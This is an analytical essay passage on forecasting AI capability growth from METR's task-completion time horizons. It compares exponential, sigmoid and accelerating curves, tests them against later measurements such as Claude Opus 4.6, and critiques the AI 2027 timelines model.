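The 197-day figure uses the original values for the three oldest models, which METR did not retest. New tasks changed the recent rates by about a fifth, while moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 more than halved the doubling time.

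### Hindcasting the time horizon

Kwa and colleagues tested their trend on older models, which could have contradicted it. They first measured models from 2023 onwards on the longer tasks, which eventually gave a doubling time of 172 days. To see whether the trend extended further back, they needed tasks easy enough for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so they wrote 66 very short ones without looking at how AI models performed on them. The full trend had a doubling time of 207 days. The difference was within the margin of error, so the older models did not contradict the trend.

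METR's published values on the original suite can also be used to test forecasts from earlier models against a known result. Each row below shows the horizon forecast for late November 2025, starting from the best model at a given date and assuming that growth continued at the average rate from GPT-2 to that model. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a measured horizon of 289 minutes.

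| Starting model | Doubling time up to then | Forecast | Error of the forecast | Error of "no growth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (5.4 minutes) | 203 days | 157 minutes | 1.8 times too low | 54 times too low |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (8.5 minutes) | 216 days | 94 minutes | 3.1 times too low | 34 times too low |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (56 minutes) | 206 days | 141 minutes | 2.1 times too low | 5 times too low |

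The trend easily beats the naive rule from every starting date. Its errors correspond to a delay of six months to a year. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so two of the three forecasts are within measurement error. But nobody could have made the first two forecasts at the time, because METR only introduced the measure in 2025.

The forecast for the next record was further off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 60-minute time horizon on the new suite, and doubling every 206 days from there gives a little over three hours by February 2026. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours. Between those two models, the horizon doubled about every 97 days. A forecaster who trusted the seven-month doubling correctly expected growth to continue but badly underestimated its speed.

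### A plateau that didn't hold

The rival S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, comes from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani published in February 2026. They fitted it to 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential on the same horizons.

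With horizons in minutes, those figures correspond to typical misses of about 18 and 5 minutes. The sigmoid has the smaller error, but the comparison is in-sample, which favours the curve with more adjustable parameters. Ge and colleagues also fitted their sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes, the same measure they used for the comparison, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons.

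A least-squares fit to horizons measured in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. Missing a horizon of 173 minutes by 20% adds about 1,200 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of 100 adds only about 11.

In a rough reconstruction, a sigmoid with the same inflection date and a ceiling of 215 minutes has an error of about 30 on METR's original values, close to the published 27. But the curve would fit very poorly on a logarithmic scale, because it gives GPT-4 a horizon of 15 seconds, when METR measured more than five minutes, and gives GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second.

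Later data provide a better test because a sigmoid implies a specific ceiling. The curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. On the original suite, o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 scored 109 minutes in July. The height at the inflection point in early June was therefore about 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

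Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the sigmoid's data, had already passed that ceiling on the same suite, though its wide interval makes this weak evidence by itself. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, 3.6 times the ceiling. METR then put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, nearly five times the ceiling.

The change of suite makes this comparison less exact, but the results probably still contradict the plateau. The largest increase METR listed for any model was 55%, for GPT-5, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 5 hours 10 minutes. METR's lowest published estimate for Opus 4.6, after excluding public tasks and correcting for noise, is 5 hours 9 minutes. Opus 4.6 comes down to the ceiling only if the largest increase is combined with this lowest estimate, and Mythos Preview scored higher still.

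These results refute a plateau at about three hours. They don't confirm the seven-month exponential, which gives less than four hours for February 2026 when started from the last model in the sigmoid's data. They also don't rule out a later plateau. Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for the abilities of base models and one for the gains from reasoning training. It put the inflection for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. That version stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier results gave little evidence for one over the other.

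METR had a good reason not to forecast with a sigmoid. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small changes in the early data can move the curve's ceiling enormously.

Measurements after July 2026 could test the two-part model, but METR warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it was then using. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. It added much longer tasks and described capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

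### Testing the curve behind each point

Every point on METR's chart is itself the output of a fitted model, and that model can be wrong as well. A study of METR's own assumptions in March 2026, by METR (2026), followed the discovery of a mistake in the fitting code that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. (Correcting it lowered them by up to 20%.)

Simulating data from the fitted curve would show that it predicts too few failures on very short tasks. If the curve predicts 99.9% success, 200 simulated attempts will contain a failure only about one time in five. Real AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a model that succeeds 90% of the time would fail about 20 of 200 attempts. The curve can only fit such failures by becoming flatter everywhere, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

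METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons after changing the records so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

Other curves gave values for Opus 4.6 that varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. To compare the curves, METR left out whole families of similar tasks, refitted each curve and predicted the missing results. The version that predicted them best gives every AI model the same slope *β* and puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours.

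Task lengths are noisy too. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks in a noisy list tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the size of this effect in two steps:

1. Add artificial noise to the task lengths, 200 times at each noise level, and record how the horizon changes.
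2. Extend that relationship back to a noise level of zero.

This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. But adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%, so METR could not rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

Doubling an AI's time horizon may not always represent the same improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

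This could explain some of the fast growth since 2023, because the best models crossed the easy stretch during 2024. It can't explain the 97-day doubling between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, since both were well past 30 minutes.

### Which inputs move the date

Kwa and colleagues also forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They wrote that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, which the interval does not include.

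The table repeats the calculation from Opus 4.6. The last column uses its horizon on METR's private tasks alone, 7 hours 11 minutes.

| Doubling time | From 12 hours | From 7 hours 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | February 2028 | July 2028 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2027 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | January 2027 | March 2027 |

The forecast date responds sensibly to changes in the starting point and the growth rate. A 40% lower starting point delays it by two to five months, while the choice of growth rate moves it by more than a year. The date therefore depends more on whether the long-term or the recent trend continues than on the debated curves and noise, unless the errors also change the trend.

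The forecast omits an important input, compute, so it gives the same date whether developers keep building data centres or stop tomorrow. Whitfill and colleagues' model includes compute, but only by assuming how horizons respond to compute.

A METR investigation, published on 5 November 2026 after about eleven weeks inside Anthropic, suggests that progress can also speed up without faster growth in compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty.

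If that is right, a forecaster who extended compute and assumed steady progress in algorithms would have missed the acceleration. Readers can't check the claim themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also noted that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

### What remains without Moore's law

Removing the analogy barely weakens METR's forecast. Kwa and colleagues measured AI models directly, and their trend held up in a test on older models and did far better than "no growth" in the hindcasts. A different measure of capability also supports the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used about 60% of the models in METR's data to map its combined test score to time horizons, and kept the rest for checking. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Under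 that mapping, horizons double every four to five months.

The step from tests to real work has weaker support. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can usually mark them. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 features, such as unclear goals or an environment that changes by itself. The average score was 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered AI success by about 8 percentage points.

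Still, progress wasn't visibly slower on the messier half of the tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. This is the best evidence that the trend carries over to harder conditions, but no task scored above 8 for messiness, so there is no evidence for scores of 9 to 15.

A time horizon also depends on whose working time is used to measure it. On a few problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI models performed about as expected from the contractors' times. If that ratio held for long tasks, a 12-hour horizon would cover work that takes an experienced insider between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would take 10 to 18 months to grow enough to make up the difference.

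The November 2026 update tested judgement more directly. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in checkable software tasks is good evidence about such tasks, but a forecast that uses it to date the automation of all research borrows authority from a related kind of work.

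One of the paper's main authors made a similar complaint in a January note (METR, 2026), writing that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use METR's data in this way is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that does the coding in AI research better and much faster than a company's best engineers. One method in the accompanying timelines model extends METR's horizons until they reach the length the forecasters thought such a system would need.

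The modellers gave substantial weight to a curve that grows faster than an exponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 10\,d\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n})$$

This never exceeds 10*d*, however large *n* gets. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value.

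The next table shows how that changes a forecast of when the horizon reaches one working month. The forecast starts in late February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. The first doubling takes five months in every case. The other rows show what the forecast would be if AI had been far less capable at the start.

| Horizon in February 2025 | Plain exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
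|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | March 2028 | May 2027 |
| 1 minute | September 2030 | April 2028 |
| 1 second | February 2033 | October 2028 |
| 1 millisecond | April 2037 | February 2029 |

Cutting the starting horizon from an hour to a millisecond, a factor of 3.6 million, delays the exponential forecast by nine years but the accelerating forecast by only 21 months. The full model had other parts and treated its inputs as uncertain, but wherever it used the accelerating curve, the 10% figure determined much of the result that readers might attribute to METR's measurements.

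The blogger titotal made the curve a main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), objecting that the modellers had given little justification for its shape and that it didn't match the historical record.

Run backward with the same illustrative five months, the curve reaches GPT-4's horizon in May 2023, two months late, but it reaches GPT-2's horizon in the middle of 2016, more than two and a half years before GPT-2 existed. A shorter first doubling corrects the GPT-2 date but makes the GPT-4 date less accurate. The hyperbolic curve that Kwa and colleagues tried, which also becomes infinite at a finite date, fitted their data poorly.

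Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, replied that some of the criticisms were correct, and the team made changes. He still defended faster-than-exponential growth as plausible. Kwa and colleagues themselves give an argument for it. An AI that could do everything expert humans can, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must become faster than exponential beforehand.

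That is a reasonable argument for expecting acceleration eventually. It doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025, or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last instead of 2%. If each doubling is 2% shorter and the first still takes five months, the trend reaches infinity after 250 months, at the end of 2045.

Growth since then has been fast, but that doesn't settle the matter in the modellers' favour, because a year of data doesn't show that the doubling time will keep shrinking. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon, the accelerating curve gives about 5.5 hours for February 2026 and the plain exponential gives 4.9. METR measured 12 hours, or about 7 on private tasks alone. Both curves were too low, and the gap between them is much smaller than the measurement error.

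The modellers have since changed their minds more than once. At the end of 2025 they replaced the model with the one described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, whose forecast for full automation of coding was roughly three years later than the old model's. They had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. But in November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* described the group's leaders as again forecasting a singularity fairly soon.

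Observers disagree about whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the AI 2027 scenario. After METR's Anthropic study, the blogger Zvi judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress was several months ahead. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Naam argues that progress is behind, citing data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. The length of real internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or METR's trend implied.

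Both could be right, because Zvi relies on an index of easily checked tests and Naam on data from messy work inside a company. But AI 2027's forecast depends on AI taking over the messy work, so Naam's data are more relevant to its central claim, though they cover only four months at one company.
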